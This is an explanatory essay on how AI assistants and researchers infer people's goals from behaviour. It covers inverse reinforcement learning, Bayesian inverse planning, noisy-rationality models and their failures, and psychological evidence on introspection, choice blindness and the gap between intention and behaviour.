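# Inferring what people want when their behaviour varies or runs against their goals

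## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and why cooperation needs it

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do this routinely, as when a driver slows down because a pedestrian at the kerb looks ready to cross, or someone sees a colleague searching through drawers and offers them the stapler. An AI system that acts on people's behalf must do the same, because nobody can write down in advance everything they want, and much of the evidence about a person comes from their behaviour. But people make mistakes, hold false beliefs, give in to temptation and change their minds, so one act can fit several goals.

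### The basic terms

A woman walks into her kitchen. The *state* is the current situation: the kettle is empty, the pan is in the cupboard, and it is seven in the evening. An *action* is something she can do there, such as filling the kettle, and it leads to a new state. Her *goal* is what she is trying to bring about, such as a cup of tea. Researchers write a goal down as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much the person values it, perhaps +10 for sitting down with the tea and −1 for every minute spent making it. Her *policy* is what she would do in every situation, including ones that may never come up, such as finding the tea tin empty.

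The *planner* is the process that turns her reward function into her policy, and it may be a poor one. Two people can want tea equally but behave differently, because one checks for milk before boiling the water and the other remembers it only after pouring the tea. An onlooker sees states and actions, but not the reward function or the planner, which together produce the behaviour.

Most formal work puts these pieces into a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the value of a policy from a given starting state is the expected total of the discounted rewards it brings:

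value = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a system by reward, starts with rewards and finds a good policy. Inferring a goal reverses this process by working from behaviour back to rewards.

### Reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the backward step its form:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

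The term on the left is how probable the goal is once the actions are known. On the right, P(goal) is the prior, how probable the goal was before the actions were known, and P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, how probable those actions would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each goal's product by the sum of the products for all the goals gives probabilities that add up to 1.

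Suppose a household robot is watching the woman in the kitchen. The robot is an *assistant*, an AI system that infers a person's goal and acts to help. It considers two goals, tea and pasta, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. She fills the kettle. Someone making tea does that with probability 0.9. Someone making pasta does it with probability 0.3, because some cooks boil the water in the kettle to save time. The robot multiplies each goal's starting probability by the probability of filling the kettle given that goal, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for tea and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for pasta. It then divides each product by their sum, 0.60, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Tea now has a probability of 0.75 and pasta 0.25.

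Tan (2024), in *Research Statement*, describes assistants that keep a probability distribution over a person's possible goals and act to help while still unsure. For example, a robot that puts the probability that someone wants tea at 0.75 doesn't have to fetch a mug, which might not help. It can clear the worktop, which is useful whether or not the person wants tea.

The result depends on the 0.9 and the 0.3, which are a model of how people act. Suppose this particular woman always boils her pasta water in the kettle. The right figure for pasta is then also 0.9, so filling the kettle gives no information about her goal, and the probability of tea should have stayed at 0.5. More observation makes the error worse. If she cooks pasta three evenings running, and the robot sees only the first step each time and assumes her goal is the same every evening, its probability for tea rises from 0.75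 to 0.90 to 0.96. This mismatch between the planner the assistant assumes and the one the person has is called *misspecification*, and here it leads the robot from a wrong assumption about how she acts to a wrong conclusion about what she wants.

The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe how an assistant can misjudge what a person wants because it is wrong about what the person knows. Suppose someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. An assistant that assumes the person knew cannot explain the trip by a wish for coffee, so it infers some other preference, such as a liking for walks. Steinhardt and Evans also show that a system can predict behaviour well while being wrong about the values behind it. In their example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks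 will predict the actions correctly 99% of the time, while a system that identifies the right goal but makes small errors about how the work leads to it can predict less accurately. Steinhardt and Evans point out that people's values are never directly observed, although predictions can be checked against what people do.

### Where the method came from

Economists had long inferred people's preferences from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem to AI in 1998 as *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Arora and Doshi report that one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where nobody can simply write down the reward function.

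Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two need the whole policy, while the third handles the more realistic case where only some recorded stretches of behaviour are available. The set is awkwardly large and even includes the function that gives zero to everything, since every policy is equally good under it. To break ties, Ng and Russell preferred a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This rule makes the computation efficient, but nothing in the behaviour shows that the person's real reward function has this property. They also assumed that the planner makes no mistakes, since they set out to explain "observed, optimal behavior".

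Psychologists arrived at a similar method by studying how people understand each other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She might be taking an erratic route to the place she was going all along. She might have changed her mind, or she might have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be going on to the next thing. *Inverse planning* applies Bayes' rule to a model of how people plan, to infer their goals and often their beliefs. In the paper's version, each step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, and the agent is more likely, but not certain, to take routes with a lower total penalty. This assumption is called noisy rationality.

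They tested the idea on 16 participants, who watched a dot move through a simple maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. The animation paused along the way so that participants could rate how likely each destination was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went round a solid wall, participants rated A and B about equally likely. When it went round a wall with a gap, they rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have taken the short cut through the gap. The dot moved the same way in both cases, so a method that considers only what someone does, and not what else they could have done, would miss the difference.

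Baker and colleagues then compared the ratings with several models. A model with a single fixed goal correlated with people's judgements at 0.82. The correlation was 0.97 for a model that let the goal change along the way, and 0.93 for one that allowed a stop on the way to a final goal. A simple rule, that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The changing-goal model's advantage over this rule was small on average and came from a few cases. When the latest moves fitted A and B equally well but the dot had earlier gone round the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while under the simple rule the two were about equally likely.

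In a later experiment, 23 participants saw up to four journeys by the same agent, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Their judgements correlated at 0.96 with the predictions of the model that allows stops on the way, compared with −0.03 for the single-goal model and 0.54 for the crude rule, adapted to the task. These figures measure agreement with human onlookers, who may share the model's mistakes. They do not measure how often the model or the onlookers would be right about a real person.

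### Why infer the goal when one could copy the behaviour?

Copying a person's behaviour is simpler than inferring their goals, because a system can learn what the person did in each situation without a theory of why. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a driving example. A system that copies an expert might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for the features of the expert's journeys that explain the driving. If the road is closed, the copied turn is no use, but those features can still help the system choose another route. Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, make the general argument that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still holds and may need only to be extended to the new states.

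A simpler reason for an assistant to infer goals rather than copy behaviour is that it is seldom supposed to do what the person is doing. For example, a robot that copied someone filling a kettle would fill a second kettle. Steinhardt and Evans add that people and AI systems have different tasks and available actions, so a policy may not carry over even when the job sounds the same, as with a driver in the 1930s and a self-driving car.

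Inferred rewards have worked in practice. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known case in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recordings, then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. But such success does not prove that the inferred reward is the true goal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A substitute reward that produces good behaviour is enough for repeating a task, but helping someone in a situation they have never faced requires a more accurate inference, and the assumed planner matters most there. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites studies in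 which a better model of human uncertainty or error improved the inferred reward.

### Why cooperation depends on it

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the study of cooperation its own research programme, in which AI research helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The programme covers four capabilities: understanding other agents, communication, commitment and institutions. To show what understanding contributes, the paper uses a small game in which two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

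| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better by choosing C whatever Row does, getting 1 instead of 0 if Row also chooses C and 0.5 instead of 0 if Row doesn't. Row likes both problems equally and only wants to work on the same one as Column. If both know all this, both choose C and each gets 1, the best result for either. Dafoe and colleagues call this a one-sided assurance game because only Row needs assuring.

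Now suppose Row does not know what Column prefers and thinks C and D equally likely. Working on C is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45 to Row on average, and working on D is worth 0.5, so Row picks D. Column picks C, and they end up with 0 and 0.5. Neither was selfish or careless, and their interests did not conflict. Both did worse because Row did not know which option Column preferred.

One clue as strong as the filled kettle would have prevented this. It would have raised Row's probability that Column prefers C from 0.5 to 0.75, making C worth 0.725 to Row and D only 0.25. C becomes the better choice once that probability passes 11/21, or about 0.52, so a much weaker clue would also have been enough.

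Knowing what others want does not solve every problem of cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, another game that Dafoe and colleagues discuss, two hunters do best if they hunt the stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does badly, while hunting hares is safe. Even if each knows the other's preferences perfectly, both may hunt hares because each fears the other will, so they need to communicate. The Cooperative AI Foundation also warns that the ability to understand other agents can improve deception and manipulation as well as cooperation.

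That foundation grew out of the agenda, with $15 million in funding according to GovAI's summary of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a person and a machine that should serve that person, from "horizontal" coordination among several parties whose preferences all count. Their programme concentrates on the horizontal kind and mostly takes preferences as given. The foundation likewise said in its *Research Grants 2025* call that it would generally not consider work on aligning one artificial agent to one human. But an assistant can bargain or plan well on someone's behalf only if it has that person's preferences right, so an error in vertical coordination carries over into horizontal coordination.

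Dafoe and colleagues argue that inferring a person's whole strategy from their behaviour is generally implausible, because most games allow too many strategies to search through, the strategy itself is unobservable, and people may have reason to disguise it. An observer therefore often does better to look for the causes of behaviour, such as preferences and beliefs, but these can be hard to learn too. People may misrepresent what they want when interests conflict. Even when interests coincide and people are glad to help the observer, a situation that researchers model as an assistance game, they probably cannot give a complete and satisfactory account of their preferences about broad matters, and may not have adequate conscious access to them.

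## Why people's motives are hard to read from what they do

A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing. On another evening the basket holds two apples, and she takes one. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) used this example to attack the idea, common in economics, that a set of choices can be consistent or inconsistent in itself, whatever the chooser wanted.

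Her options are taking nothing (x), taking the first apple (y) and taking the second (z). From the menu {x, y} she picks x, and from {x, y, z} she picks y. This breaks a standard condition that economists call contraction consistency, which says that someone who picks an option from a menu should also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. She picked y from the longer menu, so removing z should not have changed her choice. No single ranking of x, y and z fits both evenings, because she chose x over y on the first and y over x on the second.

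Yet she wanted the same thing both times, an apple if she could have one without being rude. The observer mistakenly treated taking the last apple and taking one of two as the same option, "taking y". Once the observer separates them, her choices no longer contradict each other.

An inconsistency in someone's choices is real if it remains after the observer has described the options by everything the person cares about. Suppose a shopper choosing between a wool shirt and a cotton one picks whichever hangs on the right, yet agrees that position is no reason to prefer a shirt. An observer could add "hangs on the right" to the description and find a ranking that fits her choices, but she would not recognise that ranking as her own.

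Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, generalised the repair of Sen's example. They write a norm as a list of pairs, each a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. The guest's norm has one pair, which forbids taking y from the menu {x, y}. Her choice then only has to be at least as good as every permitted option. A single ranking that puts either apple above nothing now fits both evenings. On the first evening x was the only permitted option, so leaving the apple is no evidence about whether she likes apples. A household robot that treated this as evidence that she dislikes them might stop buying them.

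Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on what a norm may forbid, so an observer could explain any behaviour by supposing a norm against everything the person didn't do. This explanation is credible only if there is independent reason to believe in the norm, such as knowing how people behave at dinner. Sen himself concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

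### Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences

Revealed preference, the theory that Sen was criticising, goes back to work by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. In its simplest form, the theory is that a person who picks x when y is available reveals a preference for x over y. Its best-known requirement, the weak axiom, is that the same person does not then pick y from another menu that also offers x. Part of the theory's appeal is that economists can study what people do without speculating about their minds.

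In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura also discuss, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but would have stayed at home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Under the weak axiom this is a reversal, because adding an option the person would never take changes their choice between tea and staying at home. The choice changes because the person learns something about the host from the longer menu, not because of manners. Bossert and Suzumura explain both choices with a fixed ranking and a change in the person's belief about the house. From best to worst, the ranking is tea in a house that is presumably free of cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house where people take cocaine, and cocaine itself.

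The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice cannot reveal a person's preference on its own, because it also depends on what the person thinks each option will lead to. Suppose people carry an umbrella whenever the probability of rain, multiplied by how much they mind getting wet, is greater than the nuisance of carrying it, which is 1. One person thinks the probability of rain is 0.5 and minds getting wet at 3. Another thinks it is 0.05 and minds getting wet at 30. Each expects to lose 1.5 by leaving the umbrella behind, so both carry one. An onlooker cannot tell from the umbrellas alone who minds getting wet more, but could if they knew what forecast each person had heard.

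Choices are still evidence of what people want. Both of Sen's characters have steady preferences, and an observer who knows the table manners, or what the visitor believed about the host, can infer those preferences from their choices. But the observer has to learn these things from something other than the choice itself, and the obvious way is to ask the person.

### Asking people for their reasons

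Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot report accurately what caused their own judgements and choices. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

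In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a word-association task that asked them, for example, to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the answers the pairs were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. When the researchers asked why they had given those answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

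Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own responses by applying a theory of what usually causes such responses, rather than by observing the cause directly. Their explanations are then right when the real cause is also a plausible one. A study of readers' reactions to a scene from a novel fits this account well. Most readers whose copy described a baby's messy crib said the description made the scene more moving, but readers whose copy left it out found the scene just as moving. When the second group then read the description and guessed what it would have added, their guesses closely matched the first group's reports. Reading the description as part of the scene gave people no better knowledge of its effect than guessing did.

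These studies show that people can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often. Nisbett and Wilson said they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong in them, though they added that their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The researchers also asked about the causes of people's behaviour rather than their aims. A shopper who doesn't know that position swayed her choice may still know that she wants good stockings, and an assistant needs to know her aim more than what swayed her.

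Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested something closer to knowledge of aims. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes, or two films, that differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to each person's choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82.

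Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified their full method, including whether they had used particular shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' estimates of the weights correlated with the fitted ones at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the correlations for the choosers' own estimates, which were unpaid. The observers were in much the same position as an assistant that watches and never asks. The choices did contain the information, since the researchers' models extracted the weights from them. But those models had 100 carefully varied choices and a short list of attributes that could matter, neither of which is available to an assistant in someone's kitchen.

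However, Morris and colleagues had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) discusses the possibility that people miss their own mental processes because they are not paying attention to them, and proposes testing whether training would make their reports more accurate. If inattention is the reason, accurate reports from attentive participants may not generalize to people who are unexpectedly asked why they bought something.

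### Choice blindness

Later experiments tested people's knowledge of their choices by secretly changing what they had chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants pointed out the swap at once in 13% of 354 trials. They showed any sign of detecting it, including in interviews afterwards, in no more than 26%.

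Most people explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found their explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some reasons could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others fitted only the original, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen it because the woman smiled. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

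The low figure depends partly on when and how researchers check whether people noticed the swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) describes a computerised version with 32 people in Singapore. Participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately, but 75% of participants had mentioned a swap by the end, after the researchers asked whether there had been any problems.

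Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people notice when their choice has been swapped but keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 participants chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of the choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the swaps, they correctly picked out 83% of the ones they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who never spoke up, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

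The result was weaker for faces, which the original study used. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, although their pupils again widened. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the 2005 study had confirmed that participants were not simply afraid to say that something odd was going on. Probably some people in these experiments miss the swap and others notice it but stay silent, in proportions that vary with the pictures and the procedure.

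The dispute matters less than it might seem for an assistant that relies on people's explanations. Eight of the ten silent participants in the photograph experiment said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. So even people who know what they chose may give a false explanation, fluently and without meaning to deceive, because the question seems to require an answer.

### From stated intention to action

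An assistant could instead ask people what they intend to do, but intentions only partly predict behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report that intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.53 across 422 studies, so differences in intention account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies with 47,548 participants.

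A correlation between intentions and behaviour does not show how much changing an intention would change behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore collects 47 experimental tests in which a treatment strengthened people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour (0.36 standard deviations).

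The gap between intention and behaviour comes mainly from people who mean to act and don't. In Sheeran's review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act failed to do so, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. In these areas, then, behaviour is much easier to predict when people don't intend to act than when they do. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar figure for physical activity, with 46% of those who intended to be active not following through.

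Sheeran and Webb list several reasons why people fail to act on their intentions. An assistant that judged these people only by their actions would therefore have poor grounds for concluding that nearly half of them had never wanted to exercise. Some people simply forget. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants failed to carry out an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% failed when they also had something else to attend to. People also miss brief opportunities, fall back on habits, avoid checking their progress because they might not like what they find, and have second thoughts when it is time to act. Someone who forgot to go running presumably still wants to run, whereas someone who had second thoughts may not. An onlooker cannot tell them apart, because neither is running.

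Jekauc and colleagues argue that researchers have also measured the gap between intentions and behaviour badly. Researchers may ask whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, then compare the answer with minutes of activity in a single week. Intentions also change over time. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, around half the variation in intentions to be active was within individuals rather than between them. Some people who didn't follow through may therefore have already dropped the intention. Jekauc and colleagues recommend asking repeatedly about a specific occasion, such as asking each day from Monday to Friday whether someone intends to go to Friday's class.

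### Seven explanations for one act

Suppose a woman says on Monday that she will go to Friday's class, but on Friday evening she is sitting in a café. Each of the following possible explanations would call for different help from an assistant.

- Random error: she misread the clock, a slip that could as easily have made her early as late.
- False belief: she wants to go to the class but thinks the gym has closed for the week.
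- Temptation: she set out for the class, smelled the cakes and went in, abandoning a plan she had endorsed that morning and will wish tomorrow she had kept.
- Limited planning: she stopped for a quick coffee without thinking ahead to the queue and the bus she would miss.
- Learning: she has tried neither the class nor the café before, and is still finding out which she enjoys.
- A changed goal: on Monday she wanted to get fit, and by Friday she no longer does.
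- Concealment: she never wanted to go, and said she would because the friend who asked her teaches the class.

If her errors were random, they would average out over many Fridays, and her attendance would show what she wanted. But a false belief that nobody corrects, a café she passes every week, or a habit of not thinking ahead could keep her away every time. Each would be a *systematic deviation*, a departure from the best action that recurs in the same direction. Watching her for longer would then mislead an assistant further, as it did with the pasta cook's kettle.

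## Treating departures from the goal as random error

Many methods for inferring goals assume that people's errors are random. A person usually does what serves her goal best, sometimes does something slightly worse, and seldom does something much worse. This is *noisy rationality*, which Baker and colleagues assumed in their maze experiments and which is also known as Boltzmann rationality. As a formula for the planner, it reads:

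P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the action's value to her, measured as the expected total of discounted rewards if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. β (beta) sets how strongly her choices depend on Q.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen can boil water in the kettle, worth 5 to her, or in a pan, worth 4. With β = 1 she is e times as likely to use the kettle as the pan, so she uses the kettle 73% of the time. With β = 3 she uses it 95% of the time. At β = 0 she is equally likely to pick either, regardless of their value, so her behaviour carries no information about her goal. As β grows towards infinity, the probability that she takes the best action approaches 1. Ng and Russell assumed in their original algorithms that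 people always take the best action. Only differences in value matter, so adding 100 to both options would change nothing.

If a person is modelled as an error-free planner, a single slip has probability zero given their true goal, so Bayes' rule excludes that goal permanently. With a finite β, which allows for some noise, a slip only makes the true goal somewhat less probable, and later actions can raise its probability again.

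### Where the formula comes from

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce. In Luce's theory, each option has a positive desirability score, and the probability of choosing an option is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. If the score is the exponential of the option's reward, this gives the formula above with β = 1. Boltzmann's name comes from physics, where the same expression gives the probability that a system is in a state with a particular energy.

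A second route starts from entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all the actions are equally likely. Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought this approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. Suppose a person wants high value but also acts as randomly as she can, so that her action probabilities maximise

expected Q + α × entropy

where α is the weight on randomness. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, which requires Q(a) − α ln P(a) to be the same for every action. Solving for P(a) gives P(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α), which is noisy rationality with β = 1/α. The appeal of this derivation is that it assumes as little as possible about the person's errors beyond how much value they cost her on average.

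The two versions agree for a single choice but can differ over a sequence of choices. In the first version, Q is calculated as if the person will make no more mistakes, while in the entropy version she takes her own later randomness into account.

### A smoker who wants to quit

A man wants to give up smoking but smokes on nine days in ten. Each day he has two options, and noisy rationality ties the ratio of their probabilities to the difference in their values:

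P(smoke) / P(abstain) = exp(β × (Q(smoke) − Q(abstain))) = 9

Taking logarithms gives Q(smoke) − Q(abstain) = ln 9 / β, or about 2.2/β. The difference is 2.2 if β is 1 and 22 if β is 0.1, but it is positive for every positive β. An assistant that uses this model therefore infers that he prefers smoking, because the model always assigns the higher value to the one of two options that a person takes more often.

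More data makes the assistant more confident that he prefers smoking. Suppose it compares the hypothesis that he prefers smoking by 2.2/β with the hypothesis that he prefers abstaining by the same amount. He would smoke with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so each day he smokes multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 9, and each day he abstains divides them by 9. If he smokes on nine of the first ten days, the odds grow by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. After twenty days at the same rate, the factor is nearly 2 quadrillion. The assistant treats the days when he managed not to smoke as his mistakes, and might order more cigarettes to help him.

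Letting the assistant estimate β from the behaviour does not solve the problem. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer has to infer how much she values having the task done. After six idle days, an observer who assumes random error of unknown size is very confident that she values finishing less than she dislikes the work. When she finally does the task, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it stood before the first day, because the observer now attributes all her behaviour to a high level of noise. An observer whose model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of giving extra weight to immediate outcomes, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

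### Options that are nearly the same

Noisy rationality also has trouble with choices that involve no weakness of will. Suppose two equally good paths lead round an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If the right-hand path is split into three that differ by a step or two, there are four equally good options and each gets 0.25. The predicted chance of going left has halved, although nothing about the left-hand path has changed. The economist Gérard Debreu criticised Luce's theory on these grounds in 1960, but the problem is worse for robots, because a hand reaching for a mug can follow a continuous range of paths, nearly all of which have close neighbours.

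Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction on 77 people recruited online, who chose a route across a small grid. In the first group, who saw one route on each side, 47.5% went left. In a second group, who saw one route on the left and three similar ones on the right, 41% went left. Noisy rationality, fitted to the first group, predicted 23% for the second. Bobu and colleagues' own model predicted 47.5%, because it divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are, so a cluster of near-duplicates counts as roughly one option. The second group had only 37 people, so its result is consistent with 47.5%, but not with 23%.

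An assistant that infers preferences from these choices would make the error in reverse. If it fitted the noisy-rationality model to the first group, it would infer that people like the left-hand route slightly less than the right, by 0.10/β. From the second group, it would infer that they like the left-hand route more, by 0.73/β, because so many went left despite three alternatives on the other side. Yet the groups differed only in the routes they were offered. Bobu and colleagues point out that, in general, an observer who uses the standard formula learns too little from a path with many similar alternatives and too much from a path with few.

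Their correction needs a list of the features that make two paths similar, and it does not always help. In one experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and one of the tasks was to keep the mug away from a laptop. A robot cannot consider every possible path, so it compares the person's path with a sample of others. When the robot learned the laptop task from one person at a time, using samples of up to 100 paths, its conclusions varied less from sample to sample under the new model than under the old one. When it pooled all twelve people, its conclusions varied less under the old model. Because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, the experiment could measure this consistency but could not show which model was right.

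### Lowering confidence when behaviour looks erratic

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that a widely used method gives more confident answers when someone's behaviour makes little sense, where an observer might become less sure. For each possible goal, the method, by Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner, compares the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan that does not. If the first plan costs Δ more than the second, the goal gets the score 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives the goal's probability.

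If two goals have βΔ values of 0 and 1, their scores are 0.50 and 0.27, and the first has a probability of 65%. If the person then walks in a pointless circle that adds 3 to both values of βΔ, the scores fall to 0.047 and 0.018, and the probability of the first goal rises to 73%. The circle is equally wasteful for both goals, so it should not make either more likely. The error comes from the 1 in the denominator, which holds back the leading goal's score when βΔ is small but hardly matters when it is large. Masters and Sardina prove that the leading goal's probability rises whenever behaviour becomes more wasteful by the same amount for every goal.

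Their remedy drops the 1 and makes β depend on how efficient the person has been. For each goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes what the person has done so far. The highest of these ratios is the person's rationality score. It is 1 if the person has acted perfectly efficiently for at least one goal, and lower if they have wasted effort for every goal. In their example, a cook might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is efficient for one of these goals, but heating the oven is no use for any. The formula then sets β to a power of the score, so confidence falls as wasted effort increases.

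In one worked example, a traveller on a grid with three destinations heads straight for the first and then starts going round in circles. The older method, with β = 0.1, gave that destination a probability of 42% when the traveller first reached the circling point and 48% on the tenth visit. The new method's probability fell from 98% to 34%, which is close to treating the three destinations as equally likely. On a zigzag path, the older method with β = 1 gave one destination 98% and, a few moves later, gave a different one more than 99%. The new method gave them 63% and 60% at the same points.

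This makes an observer more cautious, but Masters and Sardina prove that their formula ranks the goals in the same order as the older one, so both formulas put the same goal first. The new formula also helps only when behaviour is inefficient for every goal on the list. The smoker walks to the shop by the shortest route, buys cigarettes and lights one. This is perfectly efficient if his goal is to smoke, so his rationality score is 1 and the observer remains fully confident.

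### What it costs to mistake a bias for noise

To measure the damage, researchers need to know what the person really wants, which for real people is the very thing in question. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known reward functions and known biases. They started from the Bellman update, the standard way of calculating the best plan:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

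V(s) is the value of state s. For each action, the formula takes every state s′ that might follow, adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of s′, and weights the result by the probability of s′. The value for the best action becomes V(s). Repeating the calculation for every state until the values stop changing yields the optimal policy. Chan and colleagues then produced different irrational planners by altering one part of the calculation at a time.

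| Part of the update | Alteration | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Better actions are only more likely | Random error |
| Probabilities P | Likely outcomes look more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities P | Good outcomes, or bad ones, look more likely than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Large amounts count for less than their size, and losses get their own weight | Loss aversion |
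| Adding r to later value | The best moment counts, not the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discount factor γ | Later rewards count for too little, or for nothing beyond a few steps | Short-sightedness |

Each alteration has a parameter that sets its strength, from mild to extreme. The first environments were 20 randomly generated worlds with ten states and two actions per state. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible sizes, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any error came from its model of the person and not from approximations in the calculation.

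The measure of success was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the observer finally gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer who learned nothing and gave all 64 functions equal probability would score ln 64, about 4.16. One who became confident in the wrong function and gave the true one a probability of one in a thousand would score about 6.9.

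Chan and colleagues found that when a person had a systematic bias, an observer who assumed noisy rationality (β = 10) could do worse than one who made no inference at all. The observer's choice of model affected the quality of inference far more than the type of bias did, and inference was fairly good for most biases when the model was right.

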